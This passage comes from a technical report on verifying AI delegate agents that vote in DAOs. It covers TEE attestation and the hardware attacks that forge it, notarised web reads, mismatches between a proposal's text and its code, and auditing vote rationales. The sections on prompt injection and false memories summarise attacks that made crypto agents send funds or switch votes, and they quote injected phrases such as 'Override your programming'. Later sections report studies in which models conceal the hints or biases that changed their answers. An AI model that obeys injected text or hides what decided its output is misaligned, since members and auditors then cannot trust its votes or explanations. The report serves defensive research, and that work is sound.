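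The NEAR Foundation's draft *AI Governance Product Roadmap* included AI delegates built as shade agents. But according to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, NEAR stopped maintaining the shade agent framework after 19 April 2026, and the framework's documentation says it has had no formal audit. The design is still a useful model, but a DAO that adopted the software now would have to find and fix its flaws itself.

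### Gateways to closed models

NEAR AI (2026) runs open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek inside TEEs. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the TEE runs only a gateway that forwards each request to the developer and returns the answer.

The gateway's attestation covers the gateway's own code. If that code confirms it is connected to the developer's real server, an outsider can conclude that it relayed the request and the answer unaltered. The attestation provides no evidence of which weights produced the answer. The developer could use a cheaper model, or an older one as Anthropic did with some flagged prompts, and the gateway would relay that answer the same way.

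A gateway would still help a member who trusts OpenAI but not the agent's operator, because an ordinary connection lets the operator rewrite the answer. She should check whether NEAR AI's optional filter is on, though, because it removes certain personal identifiers from requests. A proposal to pay a named developer might reach the model without the name, and the model would then be voting on a different text from the one the DAO published.

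### Attacks on the attestation

In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extract Intel's secret attestation keys. In both, the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that TEE.fail works because the chip produces the same encrypted output whenever it writes the same data to the same memory address, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. An attacker who gets the attestation key can sign a valid-looking attestation for any program, even one that never ran in a TEE.

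Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for their *TEE.fail* attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They produced false attestations from an Intel machine with the highest security rating. They also extracted signing keys from software inside the TEE on AMD's recent server chips, and a voting agent depends on such a key. Without needing a flaw in Nvidia's GPUs, they presented a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and ran a model with no protection.

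According to the Ritual engineer's review, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A burglar would struggle to get that control, but an operator who owns the machine already has it.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel told the researchers that a software update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory, and AMD plans no update either. Their position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind, who rent machines in data centres and rely on those centres for physical security. But many blockchain projects adopted TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

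Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a system for running AI on private messages. One would have let an insider at Meta add code through a configuration file that the system loaded after taking its measurements, and the attestation would still have passed. In a voting agent, code added this way could rewrite the prompt or the ballot. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four, and the rest were minor.

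A TEE also gives little protection against someone with administrator rights inside it. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of common cloud software can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. They suggest giving secrets only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disabling the tools that copy its memory.

### When the operator owns the machine

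An operator who keeps the machine in their own office might need only $1,000 and an afternoon to steal the agent's key or forge its attestation. They could then sign a "for" vote regardless of what the model wrote, and the false ballot would pass every check described so far. Someone might detect this by rerunning the model, but not by checking the attestation. So with $2 million at stake, a TEE on the operator's own premises offers little more assurance than the operator's promise.

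The usual response is to accept only machines in secure data centres, where an attacker would have to get the equipment past guards and cameras, probably with help from staff. But an ordinary TDX attestation identifies the chip that signed it without showing where that chip is. According to the Ritual engineer, anyone could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and get an attestation that looks like one from Google's cloud. Amazon and Microsoft do sign statements that a machine is theirs. Intel has designed a standard way for any hosting company to do this, though the tools had not shipped when the engineer wrote the review. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm in person who controls a machine.

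NEAR's contract uses the list of approved machines for this purpose. A forged attestation should still carry the identity of the chip whose key the attacker stole, so the attacker would need access to a machine on the list. By default, NEAR's software approves every machine at one hosting company, Phala Cloud. A DAO with a large treasury should probably choose its machines more carefully.

All these measures bring back trust in a named party. One reader of the Ritual engineer's review asked whether its message was that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that attestation doesn't provide physical custody, which these companies can supply for now, and that Intel's standard would let smaller hosts do the same. That is a fair defence of using TEEs, but it means accepting that they are not trustless. Xia and colleagues counted one trusted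 party for attested hardware. An agent in a data centre depends on at least two, the chip's manufacturer and the company that guards the machine, plus anyone who can approve new code.

Hiring three operators whose answers must agree would help here too, since an attacker would have to break into all three machines to change the vote. But it would also weaken secrecy, because the member's private mandate could leak from any of the three.

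Limits in the contract, such as the $1 million cap, also help because they don't depend on the TEE, which is why NEAR recommends them. With that cap, a stolen key couldn't be used in the $2 million vote, but the member would have to cast that ballot herself.

### Adding challengers and proofs

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) combines hardware with the methods from the last two sections. A TEE produces the answer and an attestation, which users can accept provisionally after about half a second. Challengers can then rerun the model and start a dispute if they get a different answer. The system also requires a zero-knowledge proof for about 1% of answers, chosen at random. An operator who has stolen an attestation key can still submit a false answer, but a challenger or a random proof may expose it.

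The researchers, who work at the company DGrid AI, tested the design in simulations and compared its cost with those of the other methods:

| Method | Cost per query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | about $45 | over 1,200 seconds (7-billion-parameter model) |
| Disputes only | about $0.06 | a challenge period, typically 7 days |
| Optimistic TEE-Rollups | about $0.07 | 0.8 seconds on average for a provisional answer |

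The last row appears to leave out most of the cost of the random proofs. If 1% of answers needed a proof that cost $45 and took 1,200 seconds, the proofs would add an average of 45 cents and 12 seconds per answer. The reported figures are plausible only if each random draw covers a large batch of answers, which would make any single answer's chance of selection much less than 1%. The proof cost is also out of date, since a Sable proof of the voting agent's whole run would cost well under a dollar.

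The random proofs add little security for a single important vote. Let ρ be the chance that the system demands a proof and *f* the chance that a challenger catches a false answer. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

$$p = 1-(1-\rho)(1-f)$$

With ρ at 1% and *f* at 50%, *p* is 50.5%, barely more than the 50% from challengers alone. If nobody reruns the model, *p* is 1%, and under the strict rule the operator's deposit would have to exceed $10 million to deter a $100,000 bribe. Most of the protection comes from the challengers, who still need repeatable arithmetic and access to the inputs. Because users in this design encrypt their queries so that only the TEE can read them, the member would have to share her mandate with challengers before they could check her agent's vote.

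Chan and colleagues also tested using a small AI model to judge the quality of answers, with no check on the computation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with the judge, and it got 0.89, almost the same as the 0.91 of an honest 70-billion-parameter model. But human ratings were 0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the larger one. A dishonest operator could presumably train a model to write voting rationales that score well with such a judge.

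The design lets users raise ρ when more is at stake, and the paper suggests proving every answer behind an automated $1,000 trade. By that standard, a vote on $2 million calls for a full proof. The TEE would still keep the mandate private and sign the ballot, while the proof would show that the promised model had produced the answer. An operator who broke into the TEE could still sign a false ballot, but anyone who compared it with the proved output would notice the difference. If the contract checked the proof before casting the ballot, a stolen key would not be enough to change the vote.

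## Checking what the agent read

A proof, a rerun or an attestation can show that the agent's model processed a particular set of documents, but not that the documents were genuine or that the set was complete (claim 3). Even a genuine and complete set can include text written to steer the model.

How much an outsider can check depends on where each document comes from.

| Input | Evidence that it is genuine | Whom the outsider still has to trust |
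|---|---|---|
| Blockchain data, including the proposal's code | Hashes that connect it to a block | Nobody beyond the blockchain |
| Ballots cast on Snapshot | Each voter's signature | Snapshot, to supply every ballot |
| Price feeds | Signatures of those who report the price | Most of the reporters |
| Forum threads and other web pages | A notarised web session | The notary and the website's owner |
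| The agent's private memory | The operator's own records | The operator and anyone who can write to the memory |

### Blockchain data and signed votes

Every Ethereum block contains the root of a tree, similar to the Merkle trees described earlier, covering all accounts and contract storage. To prove the treasury's balance at the end of day five, the operator supplies the balance and the hashes that connect it to that root. Each entry has a fixed place in the tree, so the operator can also prove that an entry does not exist, for example that the DAO's grants contract has no record of the team.

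A contract can check such a proof only if it has the block's hash, and Ethereum lets contracts look up hashes for only about the last 27 hours. The agent in the $2 million example reads everything at the end of day five, 48 hours before the vote closes, so somebody would have to save the hash in a contract within about 27 hours of that reading.

The text and code of an on-chain proposal are also on the blockchain, and the team can't change them after submission. But proposals often link to a budget or a forum post that its author can still edit.

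Voters sign their Snapshot ballots, so nobody can forge one, but Snapshot's server could leave some out. This matters for agents that read the state of the vote before choosing, such as the one Capponi and colleagues built.

### Notarised web sessions

A saved copy of a forum page proves little, because anyone can edit a file. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, doesn't solve this, because the visitor's computer and the server share the same secret keys during a session. The visitor could invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would have.

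TLSNotary is open-source software that prevents this by adding a second party, the notary, to the visitor's side of the connection. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, apply the method to AI agents. For a forum thread, it works as follows:

1. The operator's computer and the notary connect to the forum together. Each holds only part of the session's keys.
2. They jointly encrypt the request. The server receives what looks like an ordinary visit and sends back the thread.
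3. The operator can read the thread but can't forge one, because neither party has the full keys. The notary can't read it.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the session.
5. The operator publishes the thread. Anyone can check that it matches the commitment, that the notary's signature is valid and that the server had the forum's certificate.

A smart contract can do the last check too, according to IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy.

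TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster version in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the operator and the server and records it. The operator then proves in zero knowledge that their keys match this record. An attacker who can redirect the notary's connection to a fake server can defeat this version.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports that notarising a 2 KB reply over a home cable connection took 14.5 seconds in the standard version, which first uploads about 30 MB of data, and 1.6 seconds in the faster one. A 50 KB reply, roughly the length of the text in the example, takes only a second or two longer. But the software is still immature. In May 2026 PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops it, planned the first production release for later that year and had paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption.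 Without that support, TLSNotary could not notarise replies from a forum that accepts only TLS 1.3.

The weak point for a DAO is the notary. TLSNotary (2026) explains that someone who acts as the second party doesn't have to trust anyone, but people who can't join the session have to trust whoever takes that role for them. Thousands of DAO members can't all join a session, and neither can a contract. If the operator and the notary collude, they can sign a thread that never existed. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running it in a TEE, though a TEE would bring back the hardware risks described in the previous section.

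The same method works for a closed model that an agent calls over the internet. Grigor and colleagues found that notarised calls usually took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. They also built a trading agent that produced a proof for each decision. As with NEAR AI's gateway, the proof shows which company's server answered, but not which weights it used.

The operator must also give the model the same thread that the notary signed. Using the same hash in both steps is enough to show this if the outsider can check both. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a single zero-knowledge proof that certain data came from a named server and that the agent's program processed exactly that data.

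These checks establish what a server sent, which may be false. The forum's owner can rewrite a post before the agent fetches it. A price feed can correctly report a price that someone has just pushed up by buying a thinly traded token. Fake accounts can praise the team, and all their posts will pass the check. Such posts would easily manipulate the agent that Capponi and colleagues built, because it reduces a forum thread to scores for support and tone.

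### Two valid runs with opposite votes

Suppose the thread about the $2 million payment has 40 replies. In reply 31, posted on day four, a member shows that the team received $500,000 last year and delivered nothing. The operator runs the agent twice with the same model, prompt and seed, changing only what it reads.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Replies read | All 40 | 39, without reply 31 |
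| Notary's signature on each reply | Valid | Valid |
| Proof of the model's computation | Valid | Valid |
| Vote | Against | For |

If the operator submits the second run, an outsider who checks the signatures and the proof will find nothing wrong. An operator who doesn't know which reply matters can leave out each one in turn, which takes 40 runs of under a minute each. TLSNotary makes this easier because its privacy feature lets the operator hide any part of a page. The operator could also notarise the whole page on day three, before reply 31 existed.

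To remove this freedom, the operator has to commit to a retrieval rule before the proposal appears. For this vote, it might be:

- Read the on-chain proposal and the forum thread it links to, as they stood at the first block after the end of day five.
- Include every reply in full, in order, with nothing hidden.
- If the text is too long for the model, shorten all replies to the same length instead of dropping some.
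- If the forum is offline, try again every hour, and abstain after 12 failures.

The cut-off block sets the same deadline for everyone, but a forum server doesn't follow the blockchain's clock, so two honest people may fetch the page a few seconds apart and get different replies. Excluding anything posted in the ten minutes before the cut-off would avoid most disputes over which replies to count.

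Proving that a thread is complete is difficult, but any member who has a notarised copy of reply 31 from before the cut-off can easily prove that it is missing. The contract that holds the agent's ballot could then reject it during the challenge period. As with disputes over the model's output, one honest person who checks in time is enough. Many DAO forums also number the replies in a thread, so readers would notice a jump from 30 to 32, although a moderator's deletion could leave the same gap.

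Members can look for omissions only if they can get the file that the agent read. If the operator publishes only the file's hash, members can't do this check or rerun the agent. The contract could therefore refuse a ballot until the operator has put the file on the blockchain. At the late-2025 rate of 40 gas per byte, posting 60 KB would use 2.4 million gas, or 4% of a block. Ethereum also has cheaper temporary storage, which nodes delete after about 18 days. That is long enough for the seven-day vote and a timelock of up to about a week, but later investigations would need a separate archive.

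### When the description and the code disagree

An agent could read the whole forum thread and still miss the most important document, the code that the contract will run if the proposal passes. Most people vote on the written description, and no rule forces the two to match. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found such a mismatch in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs since 2016, with losses of about $201 million. Their examples include these:

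| DAO | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pepe Cash | Send about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet | Send 12.6 trillion tokens to an address that the proposer controlled |
| Fei | Trade 34,038 tokens for about $94,000 | Give an attacker administrator rights over the protocol |
| Aggregated Finance | "a" | Send 90 ether |

The Pepe Cash and Fei descriptions closely imitated earlier proposals that voters had approved. This would have made the new proposals look safer to an agent that compared them with past ones, as many people do.

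Reading the code directly isn't always possible. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) found that in about 1% of cases, the contract that a proposal would call had no published source code. Tally can display a preview of what a proposal will do, but the proposer supplies it.

Cai and colleagues instead run the proposal on a private copy of the blockchain, taken one block after the proposal was submitted. Their software casts votes from the addresses of past voters, moves the clock past the vote and the timelock, executes the proposal and lists every transfer and change of control. Anyone can repeat this from public data, so an agent's retrieval rule could require the list as an input. The method worked for 9,098 of 10,190 past proposals. The real result can still differ, because a payment may depend on a price at execution, or the code may call another contract that somebody changes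 after the vote. Repeating the simulation during the timelock would therefore be prudent.

A language model then has to compare the list with the description, and the wording of the question greatly affects how many mismatches it catches. Cai and colleagues tested two wordings on a set of 144 proposals. When they asked whether the code did anything that the description left out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught 35% of the mismatches. When they asked it to quote the passage that justified each action, it caught 86%. GPT-4o improved from 47% to 83%.

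The full system, which also requires an explicit address, amount or named operation for risky actions, caught 98% of the mismatches in a larger set of 3,864 proposals. About 18% of its alarms were false. It costs about 8 cents per proposal, which is cheap enough for a voting agent to use.

An agent shouldn't treat every mismatch as an attack, though. Among all 10,190 proposals, the researchers confirmed 544 mismatches and judged 69 of them malicious. The other 475 came from carelessness, often a one-line description of a routine change. An agent could reasonably abstain on these and alert its principal.

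### Prompt injection and false memories

Prompt injection means putting text in a model's input to redirect what the model does. A voting agent is unusually exposed because the teams asking for money write much of what it reads. The model receives the member's mandate and a team's proposal as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the proposal as if the member had written it.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked ElizaOS, popular software for building crypto agents. They first replied to an agent's post on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account", and the agent sent real money. Marking outside posts as data and telling the model not to obey them stopped this attack.

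The second attack got past that defence. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one shared memory. On Discord, a chat service, the researchers sent the agent a message containing a made-up conversation about where to send funds, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question, and the software saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, it sent the money to the attackers' address. Someone could use the same method to chat with a public voting agent and change a ballot it casts months later.

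Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with 32 tasks involving DAOs and digital collectibles, and 124 attacks on those tasks. One attack was an instruction to support a different proposal first, with the note "Pre-approved, confirmation not required". The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Every run marked retrieved text as data, and some prompts also warned the model about malicious instructions.

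| Model | Attack in retrieved text | Same, with warning | Attack in memory | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 40% | 87% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 15% | 77% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 5% | 78% | 31% |

Without the warning, the best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resisted nearly all attacks in retrieved text but only about a fifth of those in memory, probably because a false memory looks like something the user once approved. With the warning, it resisted about two-thirds of the memory attacks. Telling it to ask for confirmation before acting worked less well, and 60% of the memory attacks still succeeded. The researchers placed the false entries in memory themselves, so these figures measure how often attacks succeed once the entries are there and don't show how often an attacker would manage to plant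 them.

Extra training helped far more. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. The success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed more of its users' tasks. The test used only simple one-step tasks. An attacker might also find a kind of false memory that the training didn't cover. A DAO that adopts such a model also needs a new commitment to the model's weights, since training changes them.

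A simpler defence for a voting agent is to start each vote with an empty memory, or to accept only entries that the member has signed. The Discord attack would then fail however the model responded to the message, because the attacker doesn't have the member's key. The member would have to sign each correction, a small burden for someone who makes a few a year.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are harder to fool. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports 20 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operated a crypto wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained an injection. Both models ignored a fake invoice, and Opus refused a governance post's request to hand over ownership of a contract. But both tried to deposit money in a fake service that the documentation recommended. A separate program that checks transactions before signing them blocked the deposit.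 The test was small, and the researchers told the models they were on a test network, which may have made the models more careful.

The author of a proposal can also try to fool software that screens proposals. Cai and colleagues added four kinds of injection to malicious descriptions, including a direct command and a forged approval from the DAO's security council. Without protection, their GPT-4o detector wrongly passed up to 60% of the proposals when a single kind was used, and 68% got past it with at least one of the four. Enclosing the description in a marked block and telling the model to treat it only as data reduced the 68% to 4%. An agent could detect a forged approval by checking the blockchain, where a real one would have the council's signatures.

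Attackers get past the detector more often when they avoid commands. In another test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious descriptions in vague or misleading language. The rewrites evaded detection in about 20% of attempts when GPT-4o knew only the published method and about 30% when it had the exact prompt.

Attackers can also manipulate the summaries that agents read. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of a public consultation on Scottish independence where one participant's answer begins "Override your programming" and asks for an argument for leaving the UK. If a model writes one summary of everybody's answers, that answer can change what every reader of the summary learns about the debate. Buterin's plan has agents summarise public discussion for voters, so a single injection could affect thousands of personal agents. An agent that reads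 the original thread avoids this risk but has to process more text.

### A valid proof of a manipulated vote

Suppose a friend of the team posts a forum reply containing a hidden instruction to support the payment, and the agent votes "for" because of it. As with the friendly posts described earlier, the reply is authentic and the run is correct, so even a perfect proof of inference will certify the manipulated vote. The completeness rule also helps the attacker, because it doesn't allow the agent to skip the reply.

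*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends requiring an independent policy check to approve any high-risk action, so that deceiving the model with an injection is not enough to trigger one. This works well for payments, since a program can refuse to send money to an unknown address, but it is less useful for votes. A contract can enforce the member's $1 million cap, but below that limit it can't distinguish a manipulated "for" vote from an honest one.

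Members can investigate afterwards by deleting the suspicious reply from the published inputs, running the model again with several seeds and checking whether the vote changes. But deleting reply 31, the honest warning about the team's record, would change the vote too. A rerun can show that a reply affected the vote, but people still have to judge whether it was an argument or an attack. If they decide it was an attack, they have until the timelock ends to get the payment cancelled.

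## What a published reason shows about a vote

Members who want to know why an agent voted "against" will usually read its rationale first. Claim 5 in the earlier list has two parts: that the model wrote this text itself, and that the text bears on the choice. A zero-knowledge proof, a rerun or an attestation can establish the first part. None of them can establish the second, because "reasoning" can mean three different things:

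- The computation is the roughly 200 trillion multiplications and additions that turn the agent's inputs into its output. It determines the vote, but nobody can read it as a set of reasons.
- The thinking text, or chain of thought, is what many recent models write before they answer. The model reads its own earlier words as it writes each new one, so this text can influence the vote.
- The rationale is the explanation that the agent writes for its readers.

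A proof that covers the whole output shows that the committed model wrote both the vote and the reasons, but it would be just as valid if the reasons had nothing to do with the vote. The proof also shows which came first. If the model wrote "against" before its reasons, the reasons can't have caused the vote, so a DAO should require the reasons first. Even then, the model's answer may have been fixed before it wrote them.

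*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces readers. Researchers can't observe that process directly, and their indirect tests sometimes disagree. Plans for AI voters often overlook the distinction. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, note that DAOs have no built-in way to record on the blockchain why members voted a certain way. They expect an AI's thinking text to help by showing how it reached its recommendation.

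### Experiments with planted hints

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the model disclosed this in its text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early version of this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the answers it had changed and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

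Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, the kind a DAO can commit to. Five kinds of text hint changed about 10,300 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model had openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Young also tried a second method that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges.

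| Hint | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Disclosed, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counts any matching phrase, while Sonnet judged whether the text depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but credits its own analysis would pass the phrase match and fail Sonnet's test. The wording of the hints also affects the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, partly because Young's hints were blunter than the earlier ones. These percentages therefore can't predict how often a particular voting agent will hide an influence. Still, Sonnet found the least disclosure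 for previous answers and expert opinions, which is worrying because a voting agent may constantly read its own past votes and endorsements from respected delegates.

Rationales disclose much less than thinking text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the thinking text and the answer separately for words that referred to the hint. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. A DAO that published only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases. One that also published the thinking text would have missed it in about 12%. The choice of model makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers.

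Thinking text can also change an answer without the model disclosing its influence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted notes into the thinking text, such as one to avoid Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer 99.7% of the time without such notes and less than half the time with them. When explaining its answers, it disclosed plausible notes in 35.3% of cases and extreme ones in 5.1%. An operator who could insert such a note could steer a vote, which is another reason for a proof to cover every token.

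In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a text can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short text leaves out most of a large computation. In some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. With larger computing budgets, texts also disclosed the hint more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to call the models dishonest, but a rationale that omitted the factor that decided a vote would still mislead members who relied on it.

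Newer models may make the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that thinking text will become less useful for monitoring as models improve, because they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

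### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences in decisions that resemble a grant vote. They made two versions of each job, loan or university application, differing in one detail, and compared the yes-or-no decisions of seven models. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it rejected the first applicant, citing a high debt ratio, and approved the second, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

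The influences shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some had nothing to do with identity. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved loans at rates 3.3 and 4.4 points higher when the application had a formal tone.

Other studies disagree about how much names matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and a candidate's place on the list affected the results about as much as any name. But *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurable bias in every model it covers. The models, tasks and questions all differ, so a DAO can't tell from these studies whether its own agent's votes depend on who proposes a project.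 It has to test the model and prompt it uses.

### Testing a committed model

Anyone with the committed model, prompt and inputs can change one thing, rerun the agent and see whether the vote changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming two of the program's parameters reduced the errors to 1 in 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. A full investigation cost $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predict the effects of such edits, so for now rerunning the model is the better method.

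Suppose the agent in the $2 million vote reads all 40 replies and votes "against". Its rationale cites the warning in reply 31 that the team delivered nothing for last year's grant. An auditor should first check that reply 31 really says this. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models what fact a rejected candidate's profile lacked, and in about 32% of specific complaints the profile contained that fact. If the citation is accurate, the auditor could run three tests:

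1. Change one fact. Edit reply 31 to say that the team delivered everything on time.
2. Swap the proposer's name wherever it appears.
3. Delete the stated reason. Remove the sentence about last year's grant from the thinking text, then let the model continue to its vote.

These tests need a control because any edit can change a model's choice. Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile in one version and an irrelevant sentence of similar length in another. In the first set of models, only the fact switched the model's choice to that candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. In a second set, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

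The results below are invented. Each version has 100 runs with different random seeds, and the last column gives the difference from the control with a 95% confidence interval.

| Version | Votes "against" | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | – |
| Control, with an irrelevant change to reply 31 | 89 | – |
| Team delivered on time | 35 | −54 points (−65 to −43) |
| Different team name | 70 | −19 points (−30 to −8) |
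| Reason deleted from the thinking text | 85 | −4 points (−13 to +5) |

The team's record and name both clearly affected the vote, but only the record appeared in the rationale. The name's effect could be bias, but the model may also have learned about the team's reputation in training, so the auditor should try several other names, including well-known ones. Deleting the sentence from the thinking text had no clear effect, but the model could still read reply 31, so the vote could depend on the fact without depending on that sentence.

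Swapping the name on a proposal may leave other clues to the author's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models judge people by dialect and that identity shows through in the prose of anonymised résumés. The auditor would also have to change usernames and links, and perhaps have someone else rewrite the proposal.

The test should also be hard to recognise as a test. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested nearly always identified an audit when they received identical applications under different names side by side. A voting agent normally reads one version at a time, so it has less evidence that it is being tested.

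Software can also misread the votes. Rastogi's software at first recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the answers that could be checked. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four. An agent should therefore end its output with the vote in a fixed format.

### How many runs are enough

One pair of runs proves little, because a harmless edit can flip a close vote by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two versions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

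$$n \approx \frac{4}{d^2}$$

runs of each version if the vote is evenly balanced, and fewer if it is lopsided. The times below assume one graphics card and a minute per run.

| Difference in votes | Runs of each version | Time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 16 | about half an hour |
| 20 points | 100 | 3 hours |
| 10 points | 400 | 13 hours |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 2 days |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 6 days |

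An auditor could find the main cause of a vote in an afternoon, but would need several GPUs to detect a 3-percentage-point effect within a three-day timelock. Showing that an edit has little or no effect also takes many runs. If the vote stays the same in all 30 runs of an edited version, the edit could still change it nearly 10% of the time. After 300 unchanged runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%. An auditor who tries 20 harmless edits should expect about one false alarm, so the standard of proof has to rise with the number of tests.

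If the agent always picks the most likely word and its inference is repeatable, it casts the same vote every time it runs on the same text. The auditor then has to vary irrelevant details, such as the wording of a greeting, instead of the seed.

These tests explain one vote. To learn whether the agent generally favours certain proposers, the auditor needs many proposals, each in two versions. If the edit has no effect, votes are equally likely to flip in either direction, and a split as uneven as 25 to 7 would occur about once in 500 tries. The 890 Balancer proposals that Capponi and colleagues collected would be enough to find a large bias. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications to find effects of a few points.

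The auditor can test the audit by planting a bias. When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, their method caught 85% of the secret biases.

### Votes computed from scores

An agent's stated reasons can have a definite role in its vote if it gives them as scores. In Jansen and Verdot's design, people or AI agents score each option on fixed criteria, and published weights turn the scores into a decision. Suppose a DAO gives the team's record a weight of 0.5, the budget 0.3 and the fit with its mission 0.2, and funds proposals that score at least 6 out of 10. If the agent gives the $2 million proposal 2, 8 and 9, the total is 5.2 and the vote is "against". A 4 for the team's record would have raised the total to 6.2 and changed the vote to "for".

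A contract can do this arithmetic, so the scores determine the vote by design. Members can also see which score was decisive, and the team learns what to improve. But the model may still give a low score because of the team's name, or produce scores to fit an answer it has already reached. The auditor's tests would still be necessary, though they could measure changes in the scores, which show small effects better than yes-or-no votes do.

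### What to log and when to reveal it

Some live agents, such as Event Horizon's, don't publish their rationales at all. A DAO that wants audits needs a public log that the operator can't rewrite later. One workable division is:

| Item | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and hash of the weights and software | On-chain | Before the proposal appears |
| Hash of the prompt with a random number | On-chain | Before the proposal appears |
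| Merkle root of the inputs | On-chain | At the reading deadline |
| Hash of the full output with a random number | On-chain | With the ballot |
| Input files | Off-chain | At the reading deadline |
| Prompt, thinking text, rationale and both random numbers | Off-chain | When voting closes |

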